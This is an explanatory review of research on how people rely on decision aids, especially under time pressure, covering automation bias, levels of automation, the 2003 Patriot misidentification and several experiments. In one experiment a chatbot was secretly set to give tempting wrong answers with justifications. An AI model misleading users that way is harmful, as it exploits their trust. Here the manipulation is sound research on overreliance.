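# Decision aids that keep people in charge when they must act fast

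## What does it mean for a person to stay in charge of a decision aid?

A decision aid is a system that gives a person information, options or advice on a decision that the person formally makes. A doctor may use one to screen patients for dengue fever, a recruiter to score applicants, and an air-defence crew to tell missiles from aircraft. Organisations keep a person involved partly because someone has to answer for the decision and partly because they expect that person to catch the machine's mistakes. People often miss those mistakes. They tend to accept wrong advice along with right advice, and in an emergency they have little time to tell the two apart. Research on this problem comes mainly from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, and also from a newer literature on AI-assisted decisions.

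### Formal authority and effective control

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar and so threatens the battery. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They fired, and two British airmen died.

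The British Board of Inquiry found several causes. The Patriot computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too loose for the threat Iraq posed, and the rules of engagement did not guard well enough against the computer classifying a friendly aircraft as one. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, had also failed, as the defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament. Training had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Board thought that if they had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The American investigation put more weight on the failed equipment. It found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence, within procedures and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived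 Self-Defense'* (2004).

The crew had formal authority because they decided whether to fire, but effective control is the ability to detect a wrong output and correct it before it does harm. For that, they needed either evidence that did not depend on the computer's classification, such as a friendly reply from the jet, or enough time to watch the track develop. They had neither, so they had little basis for choosing between firing and holding fire. The American investigators' finding of no negligence makes the case more troubling, if anything, because the people in the chain followed their procedures and the error still went uncorrected.

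Jobs like this had worried researchers for decades. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of work in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them, because the usual approach leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. One of her ironies applies directly to decision aids. Engineers install a computer because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can, and then expect a person to check its decisions as they arrive.

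### Automation bias, overreliance and underreliance

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated cue as a shortcut instead of carefully finding and weighing information oneself (psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, quoted in Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024, *Michael is better than Mehmet*). It leads people to act on wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did (a commission error), or to fail to act because the aid gave no prompt (an omission error). In the second case, a crew that watches only for the computer's warnings may let a real missile through if the computer misses it.

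Overreliance is following the aid when it is wrong, measured as the share of its wrong outputs that people accept. Underreliance is rejecting the aid when it is right, measured as the share of its right outputs that people reject. (Older papers call these "misuse" and "disuse" of automation.) One minus the overreliance rate is a rough measure of effective control, because it is the share of the aid's errors that people reject.

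A hiring experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggests that people can rely less on an aid without having seen what is wrong with it. They gave 260 online participants applicant scores that supposedly came from an algorithm, and for some participants the scores were biased. When the researchers asked directly, about 60 percent of the people with biased scores had not noticed the bias. Yet the whole group with biased scores changed more of them than the group with unbiased scores did. Some people seem to have sensed that the scores were off without working out how.

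Reliance can also vary with the case, and an average rate of overreliance can hide this. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach describe earlier work by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who found no general automation bias but did find that participants followed an algorithm's negative verdict more readily when it fell on someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

The standard review of why this happens is Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), which covers both automation bias and complacency, meaning monitoring an automated system too little. They concluded that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Experts show it as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. They found that automation bias also affects both novices and experts, whether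 individuals or teams, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. They traced both problems largely to where people direct their attention, which depends on the person, the situation and the automation.

The review predates today's AI systems, and its conclusions about training cover only the kinds that researchers had tried by then. It is therefore better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size in any present-day control room. Its conclusions do explain why so much later work went into the design of the aid, since another warning is unlikely to do much for a practised expert who has already heard one and still accepts wrong advice.

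### Stages and levels of automation

A machine can take over different parts of a decision. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a decision into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. In the Patriot case, the radar acquired the track, the computer analysed and categorised it, the crew chose to engage, and the launcher carried out the engagement. The error arose during analysis and reached the crew as a label on a screen. Keeping the choice in human hands gives little protection against mistakes that a machine has already made in describing the situation.

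Within each stage the machine can do more or less. The idea of a scale of levels goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gave the scale for choosing and acting in roughly this form:

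| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing among the few, and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepting or rejecting it, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approving |
| 6 | Acts after a limited time unless the person objects | Objecting in time |
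| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Dealing with the result |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Very little |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

The scale's wording varies between versions, so "level 4" alone can be ambiguous. A presentation at GSAW (2020), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems, paraphrases the 1978 version. In that paraphrase, the computer already suggests one option at level 3, and at level 4 it selects an action that the human may or may not perform.

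Decision aids in the strict sense are at levels 2 to 5. Level 6 gives a person a veto window, a limited time to object before the machine acts. A system can also operate at different levels for different stages, such as nearly automatic analysis followed by a fully manual launch.

The scale records formal authority. At level 5 nothing happens without the person's consent, but that consent may be a formality if they cannot judge what they are consenting to. A person at level 4 who accepts every suggestion has no more influence on the outcome than a person at level 7, despite having more formal authority. Measuring how much control someone has requires counting how often they accept or overrule the aid, both when it is right and when it is wrong.

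### How to count reliance

The simplest measure of whether people stay in charge is how often they agree with the aid, but it is a poor one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures, points out that people who accept everything from a highly accurate system will perform well while merely complying with it. Their agreement rate does not show whether they would have noticed an error.

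*From Text to Trust* (2025) uses the pair of measures defined above, counting the aid's right and wrong outputs separately, and also reports the accuracy of the final decisions. The experiment tested whether analyses written by a large language model would help people who were using an AI model's advice to predict incomes and criminal reoffending. The analyses did not significantly change any of the three figures. Reporting all three is good practice because a change in one is easy to misread on its own.

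Separate counts still have a flaw, because someone who agrees with a wrong output may have been about to make the same mistake unaided. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore records a first judgement before the advice appears and looks only at cases where the two differ, since reliance cannot be inferred where they agree. If the person was right and the aid wrong, changing the answer counts as overreliance and keeping it counts as correct self-reliance. If the person was wrong and the aid right, changing the answer counts as correct reliance on the AI and keeping it counts as incorrect self-reliance. This measures influence more cleanly, but it requires people to commit to an answer first, which may alter the behaviour under study, and someone in a hurry may form no first judgement at all.

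### Why less overreliance does not always mean better decisions

Suppose the decision is a choice between two answers, so that rejecting one means taking the other. Let p be the aid's accuracy, u the underreliance rate and o the overreliance rate. The person ends up right in two ways, by accepting right advice or by rejecting wrong advice:

joint accuracy = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − o)

Take an aid that is right 90 percent of the time, and people who reject 5 percent of its right outputs and accept 80 percent of its wrong ones. Joint accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.875. The aid alone would have scored 0.90, so the person has made things slightly worse. Now let a more cautious design cut overreliance from 0.80 to 0.50, at the price of doubling underreliance to 0.10. Joint accuracy becomes 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.86. People now catch half of the aid's errors, where before they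 caught a fifth, and they get fewer answers right. These rates are invented for illustration, but the mechanism is general. In a thousand cases:

| | Aid alone | Original design | Cautious design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Right advice rejected | 0 | 45 | 90 |
| Total errors | 100 | 125 | 140 |

The person improves on the aid's accuracy only when (1 − p)(1 − o) is greater than p × u, that is, when rescued errors outnumber spoiled right answers. With a 90 percent aid there are nine right outputs for every wrong one, so the person must reject wrong advice at more than nine times the rate at which they reject right advice. With a 99 percent aid the factor is ninety-nine. Better aids make it harder for the person to add anything to the score, which gives Bainbridge's irony a numerical form. (With more than two possible answers it is harder still, since someone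 who rejects wrong advice may pick another wrong answer.)

Accuracy counts all errors equally, though, and in an emergency they are seldom equally harmful. Compared with the original design, the cautious one leads to 30 fewer cases of accepting wrong advice and 45 more of rejecting right advice. The cautious design is therefore better if accepting wrong advice does more than 45/30, or 1.5, times as much harm as rejecting right advice. In general, if the design lowers overreliance by Δo and raises underreliance by Δu, this ratio of harms has to exceed pΔu / ((1 − p)Δo).

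Compared with always following the aid, the cautious design leads people to accept wrong advice 50 fewer times but reject right advice 90 more times. It is therefore better only if accepting wrong advice is more than 1.8 times as bad as rejecting right advice. Between ratios of 1.5 and 1.8, the cautious design is better than the original design but worse than always following the aid. The original design is never the best of the three.

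It is also not always obvious which error is worse. The Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification and killed two allied airmen, but rejecting a correct one could have let a missile hit the battery. The aid's designers have to put some value on each outcome, or the design will imply values that nobody chose.

How often people follow an aid therefore does not show how well they decide. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in two thirds of cases and people who follow it in two thirds of cases. They score 100 percent if they override it only when it is wrong, but 33.3 percent if they override it only when it is right.

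*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) measures loss as the gap between the participants' actual score and the best score an ideally rational decision-maker could reach. It divides this loss in two by calculating what the rational decision-maker would score if held to the participants' overall rate of reliance. The drop from the best score to this one is the loss from relying too much or too little. The remaining drop, to the participants' actual score, is the loss from failing to tell the cases apart.

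A simplified version can be applied to the invented figures. Assume that a perfect judge could spot all of the aid's errors and so score 1.00. Under the original design, people accept the advice in 93.5 percent of cases. A perfect judge who rejected only the other 6.5 percent would score 0.965, so of the total shortfall of 0.125, 0.035 comes from accepting too much and 0.090 from rejecting the wrong items. Under the cautious design, people accept 86 percent of the advice, and a perfect judge with that acceptance rate would score 0.96. Rejecting too much accounts for 0.04 of the loss, and the loss from rejecting the wrong items has grown to 0.10. The cautious design has made people warier but no better at picking out the errors. A design that cut overreliance to 0.50 and left underreliance at 0.05 would score 0.905, narrowly beating the aid.

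Common tests for excessive reliance can miss this. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three, under which reliance may count as excessive if people accept advice more often than the system is right, accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones, or give up their own correct answers for wrong advice more often than they give up wrong answers for correct advice. The original design fails the first test, because people accept 93.5 percent of its advice and only 90 percent is right, but it passes the second. The cautious design passes both and still produces more errors. The example does not include the first judgements needed for the third test. When an interface is said to "reduce overreliance", we therefore also need to know how underreliance changed and how much harm each kind of error does.

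### Four groups of designs

Designers have tried to shift these rates in four main ways, all of which require attention that people have less of under a deadline. The first is to replace the single recommendation with several options, or with a status display that shows the situation and leaves the choice of action to the person. The second is to show how uncertain the aid is. Some aids do this with calibrated confidence figures, so that answers given at 80 percent are right 80 percent of the time, and others with prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate. The third is to require a human contribution, either by having the person record a judgement before seeing the advice or by having the machine wait for consent before it acts. The fourth is adjustable autonomy, which lets the person or the system change how much of the work the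 machine does during an operation.

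## How does time pressure change people's reliance on an aid?

People under time pressure have too little time for the checking they would otherwise do. They could rely on an aid more, because checking its advice takes too long, or less, because consulting it also takes too long. Researchers have generally expected people to accept advice more often under time pressure, and some of their results fit that expectation. They have found more consistently that people's own judgement gets worse, which leaves them less able to correct an aid whether or not they follow it more.

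### Four kinds of time pressure

Researchers create time pressure in several ways, and the person loses something different in each, so a result from one setting may not apply to another.

One way to create time pressure is to show the evidence only briefly. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed people a pair of faces for as little as two seconds, then removed the faces and gave them unlimited time to answer. People with no viewing limit usually spend five or six seconds on such a pair. In an earlier experiment that Hua and colleagues review, accuracy was near 90 percent after a two-second look and about 60 percent after a fifth of a second. Once the faces are gone, participants who are unsure can think harder about what they remember, but they can't check by looking again.

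A hard deadline limits the time for answering but leaves the evidence in view. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people 30 seconds to solve a puzzle with a chatbot available, and counted late answers as wrong. People can still check the chatbot's answer under such a limit, but reading it leaves them less time for the puzzle itself. The consequence of running out of time also matters. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) simulated an airport checkpoint in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* and told participants that a late answer would count as finding no threat, so a screener who took too long would let the bag through.

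Researchers can also display a timer, or set a target time, without enforcing it. This discourages checking, but people with a strong reason to doubt the advice can still take longer. An experiment of this kind may therefore make people look more careful than they would be where a late answer is useless. The Patriot crew, for example, had about a minute and no way to extend it.

In many workplaces the pressure comes from a heavy flow of cases. Hua and colleagues cite target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control. An officer there can study one face for two minutes, but the queue grows and later passengers get less attention. Hua and colleagues suggest imitating this by giving participants, say, ten minutes for a whole set of faces, and cite earlier evidence that an overall time budget can do more harm than a limit on each case. A budget does let people save time on easy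 cases and spend it on doubtful ones. But they have to know which cases are doubtful, and an aid that presents every verdict the same way won't help them identify those cases.

An interface that persuades people to check more could help when a time limit isn't enforced or a queue is long, but it can do much less for someone who can no longer see the evidence.

### How a deadline gives advice more weight

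Psychologists often model quick choices as the accumulation of evidence. In these models, a person keeps a running tally of the evidence for two answers and acts once it reaches a threshold for either one. An aid's advice moves the tally's starting point towards the answer it recommends. A deadline lowers the threshold because the person has less time to become sure.

The arithmetic shows why these two changes are worse together. Suppose the tally measures how sure the person is, as the natural logarithm of the odds. Zero then means an even chance, 1.5 means about 82 percent sure and 3 means about 95 percent sure. The advice gives the recommended answer a head start of z, and the person accepts the advice if the tally reaches A and rejects it if the tally reaches −A. If the person weighs each piece of evidence correctly, and the evidence arrives in small steps, then:

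share of wrong advice accepted = (e^(A+z) − 1) / (e^(2A) − 1)

share of right advice accepted = (1 − e^(−(A+z))) / (1 − e^(−2A))

The table compares how a person would do with a high threshold and with a low one. The person treats the advice as about 73 percent likely to be right, which makes z equal to 1. The settings are invented.

| How sure the person must be before acting | Errors when working alone | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
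|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 5% | 13% | 2% |
| 82 percent | 18% | 59% | 3% |

Lowering the threshold makes the person accept wrong advice more than four times as often but barely changes how often they reject right advice. The head start is the same size in both rows, but it covers a third of the distance to the high threshold and two thirds of the distance to the low one. The person accepts more wrong advice because they stop before collecting the evidence that would have outweighed it, even though they trust the aid no more than before.

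A large enough head start can settle the decision by itself. If the person knows that the aid is right 90 percent of the time, its advice is worth about 2.2 on this scale. That puts someone prepared to act when 82 percent sure past their threshold, so they will accept the advice without looking at anything else. Doing so is reasonable if all errors are equally serious and nothing better is available in time, but it leaves the person with no effective control.

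Brief viewing works differently in these models. The person's threshold can stay just as high, but the evidence stops before they reach it, so they have to answer with what they have. They may know very well that they are unsure. With little evidence on either side, the head start determines their answer.

Only experiments can show whether hurried people also change the size of the head start, because the models don't specify this. People short of time tend to speed up and concentrate on whatever seems most important, which may well be the aid's verdict. But they might equally pay the verdict less attention because they have no time to read it.

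### Screening baggage with 4.5 seconds to look

If an aid is more accurate than the person using it, following it more closely should lead to more correct decisions. Time pressure could then improve results by making people less likely to overrule it. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey raise this possibility and cite earlier experiments by Rice and colleagues in which extreme time pressure made operators rely more on automation.

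Rieger and Manzey (2020) looked for such a benefit in two laboratory experiments on baggage screening. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image. Some worked alone, some with a highly reliable aid, and others with a less reliable one. The advice appeared before the inspection in the first experiment, and between the inspection and the final decision in the second.

When the advice came first, having less time made performance worse with or without an aid, but when it came afterwards, having less time hurt only people working without one. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people working with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself.

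The evidence-accumulation account suggests why the order might matter. Advice that arrives first can bring people close to their decision threshold before they have looked, so they stop looking sooner, whereas advice that arrives after they have looked cannot shorten the inspection. The order would make no difference if people simply added the advice to what they had seen. This explanation is plausible but unproven, partly because the two orders come from separate experiments. Steady performance under pressure also does not show that people caught more of the aid's mistakes, because they could have kept their scores up by relying on the advice whenever a short look left them unsure.

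To see how much people check, researchers need to observe the checking directly. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey did this by having 45 novices uncover each X-ray image with a small window that they moved with the mouse and that showed about a sixteenth of the image at a time. Half of the participants had 5 seconds per bag and half had 10, with a countdown on the screen. For half of the trials, an aid announced whether the bag held a threat and repeated its verdict with a red or green frame around the image. It was right 85 percent of the time, with eight false alarms and one missed weapon in each block of 60 bags.

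People with 5 seconds detected threats less well than people with 10, and they uncovered less of the image when the bag held no threat. A thorough search of such a bag normally takes longest, because the searcher finds no weapon and must continue until they have seen enough. Catching an aid's misses requires the same kind of search, because a screener told "no threat" can find out whether the aid overlooked a weapon only by continuing to look. The aid lowered performance overall, which the researchers attributed to its being only moderately reliable.

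In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey, 2024), a more reliable aid better protected people's performance from time pressure. Participants searched for target letters in a simulated medical image, and the researchers again tracked how much they searched. Time pressure varied from trial to trial in one experiment and from block to block in the other. It reduced people's ability to tell images with a target from images without one when they worked alone, but not when they worked with the highly reliable aid.

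They also searched less, both when time was short and when they had the aid, and Rieger and Manzey concluded that people followed the advice without checking it thoroughly. Yet people with the aid still overruled it often enough to be less accurate than the aid alone at every level of time pressure. A partial search may raise doubts about the advice without providing enough information to resolve them.

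### Matching faces after a two-second look

Hua and colleagues separated people's own judgement from the effect of advice. Their 129 online participants judged whether pairs of photographs, shown for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, were of the same person. After the faces disappeared, participants gave a first answer, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer. The system got two of the 26 pairs at each time limit wrong, and the researchers told participants its true accuracy, 92.3 percent.

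The first row of this table follows by arithmetic from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.

| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Final answers correct | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Answers changed after the advice | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |
| Relative fall in accuracy when the system was wrong | 44.4% | 45.3% | 31.1% |

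Advice helped most when people had seen the faces for only two seconds, and it roughly halved the accuracy gap between two-second and ten-second looks. Participants were still much less accurate than the system. They made between 202 and 224 errors per thousand cases, while someone who accepted all its verdicts would have made 77.

People changed their answers more often after a two-second look than after a ten-second one, and the paper's title describes this as greater reliance. Hua and colleagues point out a simpler reason. First answers were less accurate after the short look, so they disagreed more often with a system that was usually right, and people had more occasions to change their minds. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that participants changed their answers in about half of all disagreements after either look, though the exact share depends on how often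 their first answer was right when the system was wrong. This would mean that the short look mainly made people worse at the task, and made them only slightly more willing to accept the system's answer, if at all.

Hua and colleagues predicted that people would accept more of the system's errors under greater time pressure, but the difference was not significant. This is weak evidence of safety, because the system was wrong on only six pairs in the whole experiment. The approximate figures in the last row of the table fit the prediction. After seeing a wrong verdict, people gave up a larger share of their correct first answers at two and five seconds than at ten. Hua and colleagues call for an experiment with more errors to settle the matter. In an earlier version they ran with easier faces, the results also followed the predicted pattern, but none of the effects were significant.

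Switching was more clearly related to how sure participants were of their first answer. When they had described that answer as a guess, they switched to the system's answer on 30 percent of the trials where it was right and 33 percent of those where it was wrong. When they had felt definite, they switched on 6.7 percent of trials in either case. They were using their own uncertainty to decide when to defer, which was sensible on the whole because their guesses were less accurate than their definite answers. But this doesn't protect people when the system is wrong on the same cases they are unsure about. Hua and colleagues had placed the system's errors on pairs that were close to the borderline for the underlying recognition software, where a real system's errors might well fall.

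Participants could not look at the faces again after seeing the verdict, even in the ten-second condition, so the experiment tested how people weigh advice against a memory. It did not test whether keeping the faces on screen would have helped them catch the errors.

### Solving puzzles in 30 seconds

Shaw and Nave's preprint covers three experiments in which people could choose whether to consult a chatbot. Participants answered seven puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. ČT24's *Lidé kapitulují před AI, varuje výzkum před dalekosáhlými dopady*, a Czech news report on the work, gives an example. If five AIs write five programs in five minutes, how long would a hundred AIs take to write a hundred programs? The tempting answer is a hundred minutes, but the correct answer is five.

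The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short justification each time. They call adopting such an answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender." In their first experiment, with 359 people and no time limit, participants without the chatbot got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71.0 percent right when it was instructed to be right and 31.5 percent when it was instructed to be wrong. Participants with the chatbot were also more confident than those without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

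The second experiment tested time pressure on 485 people. About half of them had 30 seconds for each puzzle, and the rest had as long as they liked. Among those who consulted the chatbot, the rates of following it were:

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right answers | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong answers | 74.6% | 72.3% |

Shaw and Nave expected time pressure to increase reliance on the chatbot, but these figures show no increase. People followed wrong answers about as often with the limit as without it, and they followed right answers less often. They seemed less selective under the limit, but the difference between its effects on right and wrong answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.102). Some of the drop in following right answers may also come from people who opened the chat and then ran out of time. People opened the chat on slightly fewer puzzles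 with the limit (49.9 percent) than without it (53.9 percent).

The figures for wrong answers also include people who would have made the same mistake unaided, because the chatbot's wrong answer was always the one people tend to reach by themselves. On the one puzzle that everyone attempted without the chatbot, accuracy was 46.9 percent without a time limit and 32.6 percent with one, so hurried people made more mistakes even without its help.

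News reports gave the time limit more importance than these results support. ČT24 reported that dependence on AI was strongest when people had uncomfortably little time. Exame's *Usuários de IA abrem mão do pensamento crítico e aceitam respostas erradas* (2026), a Brazilian report, said that 12 percent of people corrected the chatbot under the limit. The correct share was 6.2 percent, and 12 is the size of the fall in percentage points.

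Shaw and Nave's own pooled analysis of all three experiments contains a figure that is easy to misread in the same way. They report that time pressure increased cognitive surrender with an odds ratio of 3.19, which sounds like a threefold rise. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88, so the estimate is very imprecise. It also appears to compare people who accepted a wrong answer only with those who rejected it and then solved the puzzle. People who rejected the wrong answer and still failed to find the right one are missing from the comparison. Working back from the changes that Shaw and Nave report gives the full picture for puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong:

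| | No limit (approximate) | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the wrong answer | 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and answered correctly | 18% | 6% |
| Rejected it and answered wrongly | 6% | 14% |

Acceptance rose by about four percentage points. (In the analysis of the second experiment alone, acceptance fell by about two points, so the pooled analysis must classify answers somewhat differently.) The odds ratio is large because successful corrections fell by two thirds. About three quarters of the people who rejected a wrong answer found the right one when they had no time limit, compared with fewer than a third when they had 30 seconds.

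The pooled analysis also measures how much people's accuracy depended on whether the chatbot was right. Without time pressure, the odds of a correct answer were 15.5 times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. Under time pressure, they were 14.3 times higher. The chatbot strongly influenced people's answers in both conditions, but the deadline did not increase its influence.

For some people, the chatbot may have been more worth following when time was short. Among participants who opened the chat at least twice, accuracy under the time limit was 71.3 percent when the chatbot was right and 12.1 percent when it was wrong. People without the chatbot managed 32.6 percent, so using it under the limit would improve accuracy if it were right more than about 35 percent of the time. With no limit, that threshold rises to about 44 percent. The comparison is loose because the frequent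 users chose to open the chat that often and may have differed from other participants. Still, it illustrates why relying more on an aid under pressure is not always a mistake, since a mediocre aid becomes relatively more useful when people's own judgement gets worse.

### Rewards and feedback

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave tested a different kind of pressure, the pressure to answer correctly. They paid some of their 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. With these incentives and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot rejected its wrong answers 42.3 percent of the time, up from 20.0 percent, and accepted its right answers 92.2 percent of the time, up from 87.6 percent.

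Overreliance and underreliance both fell, which is what a designer would hope for. People had become better at telling good advice from bad, whereas the invented cautious design in the earlier example only made people warier. But people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers they saw, so they were some way from effective control. Suppose they used a 90 percent accurate aid with the same rates of overreliance and underreliance, and always found the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Joint accuracy would rise from 0.81 to 0.87, which is still below the 0.90 they would get by accepting everything.

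The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. This matters for emergencies because most people making urgent decisions already have strong reasons to get them right, but they often lack prompt feedback on whether the aid was correct. An air-defence crew, for example, may learn that only after firing. Shaw and Nave's participants also had no time limit. Rewards and feedback both seem to work by getting people to think longer, so they may not have worked as well if participants had only 30 seconds.

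Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, found a similar but incomplete benefit from incentives. In five experiments with 3,132 people, participants could always decline to answer a difficult question, and the researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, people sought and followed the advice less and declined more often, though still far less often than people who had no AI. Because the advice was always wrong, following it less was always an improvement, so the experiments cannot show whether people got better at telling good advice from bad or just trusted all of it less. Declining also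 matters in urgent work, where it means waiting or passing the case to someone else, and people who feel sure are unlikely to do either.

### Does pressure make people more trusting, or less able to check?

The evidence that time pressure makes people follow an aid more is strongest in tasks where everyone sees the aid's answer. People searched less in the visual-search experiments and changed their answers more often after a short look at faces. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open a chat and read a reply, which used up part of their 30 seconds, and they did not follow it more. Consulting such an aid takes time away from the person's own thinking, which may explain the difference, but the tasks differed in so many other ways that the comparison proves little.

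The evidence also doesn't settle whether time pressure makes people less selective. Hua and colleagues had too few errors to detect a moderate effect, and Shaw and Nave's figures suggest lower selectivity but don't establish it. Under the accumulation model, time pressure should greatly increase acceptance of wrong advice and barely change acceptance of right advice. Neither experiment clearly found that pattern. In the puzzles, most people accepted wrong answers even with unlimited time, so a deadline could not have increased acceptance much.

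There is much stronger evidence that time pressure makes people perform worse without an aid. This happened in baggage screening, letter search, face matching and puzzles, with both brief viewing and hard deadlines. An organisation could therefore find that its staff accept advice equally often on quiet and busy days, and wrongly conclude that they check it equally well. On busy days, just as many people might reject the aid's errors, but fewer of them might know what to do instead.

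How much that matters depends on what people must do after rejecting the aid's answer. The Patriot crew could have held fire just because they doubted the label, without a better identification of the aircraft. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis still has to treat the patient for something. When people have to choose another answer, a design that makes them doubt the aid will often lead them from one wrong answer to another, unless it also puts the alternatives, or the evidence for them, where a hurried person can use them.

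## Is it safer to show several options, or only the situation, than one recommendation?

Suppose a warship's radar picks up an approaching aircraft whose pilot does not answer radio calls. The captain has perhaps two minutes to decide what to do. Software could show a status display of the aircraft's height, speed, route and any identification signal. It could instead show an option list, with actions such as repeating the warning, sending a fighter to look, or preparing to fire. Or it could give a single recommendation, which some researchers call a command display.

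| Design | What the captain still has to do | How a software error can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Status display | Interpret the evidence, think of possible actions and choose one | The data are false or incomplete, or the display labels the aircraft wrongly |
| Option list | Compare the actions and choose one | The best action is missing, or a bad one is at the top |
| Single recommendation | Accept or reject it | The captain accepts a wrong action |

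The argument for withholding a recommendation is that a captain must then look at the evidence before choosing an action, and may notice that something doesn't fit. But this takes time, and a captain who interprets the evidence alone may get it wrong. Experimenters have found partial support for both arguments, and have also found that displays of evidence protect against mistakes better than lists of options do.

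### Status and command displays

In an early study, Crocoll and Coury (1990) compared two kinds of decision aid on an air-defence task similar to the captain's. Participants used software that was sometimes wrong to help them identify targets and decide whether to engage. Some saw status information about the target and had to identify it themselves, while others saw a recommended identification. Wrong output did more harm to those who saw recommendations, according to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*.

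Pilots showed a similar pattern when dealing with ice on an aircraft. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed whether ice was forming on the wing or the tailplane, and nine had a command display that also recommended a response. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, when the ice appeared and whether the pilot knew that kind of icing.

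Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were inaccurate, pilots using either one handled the ice worse than pilots with no aid. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) explain in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that this happened mainly because pilots followed the aid even though the motion they could feel contradicted it. Errors did the most harm with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. A pilot meeting a kind of icing for the first time has much less to compare with the screen than one who knows how it feels.

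The status display was therefore safer, but still far from safe. One likely reason is that it already contained a conclusion. A pilot who knows the procedure for each kind of icing has little left to decide after learning which kind it is. The label on the Patriot crew's screen was also a conclusion. A person must work out more from a display that shows height, speed and the lack of an identification signal than from one that shows the word "hostile", although both fit the usual definition of a status display.

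Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Taken strictly, this would rule out command displays in almost all such work. The conclusion makes sense if status displays help nearly as much as command displays when the aid is right, because using them then gives up little and avoids the larger losses from wrong commands. But a recommendation may help people much more when it is right, and an experiment on battlefield decisions found such a difference.

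### Do option lists beat a single recommendation?

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) built a simulation in which participants used a map of enemy and friendly units to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to fight it. They compared four kinds of support. One showed possible pairings of enemy and friendly units with facts such as the distance between them, and left the choice to the participant. The other three gave a ranked list of every possible pairing, the top three pairings, or only the best one. The aid was right 80 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in another.

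Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, one of whom worked on the original experiment, describe how accuracy changed with each kind of support. Manzey and colleagues add that wrong advice did the most damage when it was a specific recommendation.

| What the aid showed | Accuracy when the aid was right | Accuracy when the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pairings with facts about each | Smallest gain | No significant fall |
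| Every pairing, ranked | Larger gain | Sharp fall |
| The top three pairings | Larger still | Sharp fall |
| The best pairing only | Largest gain | Sharp fall, the largest of the four |

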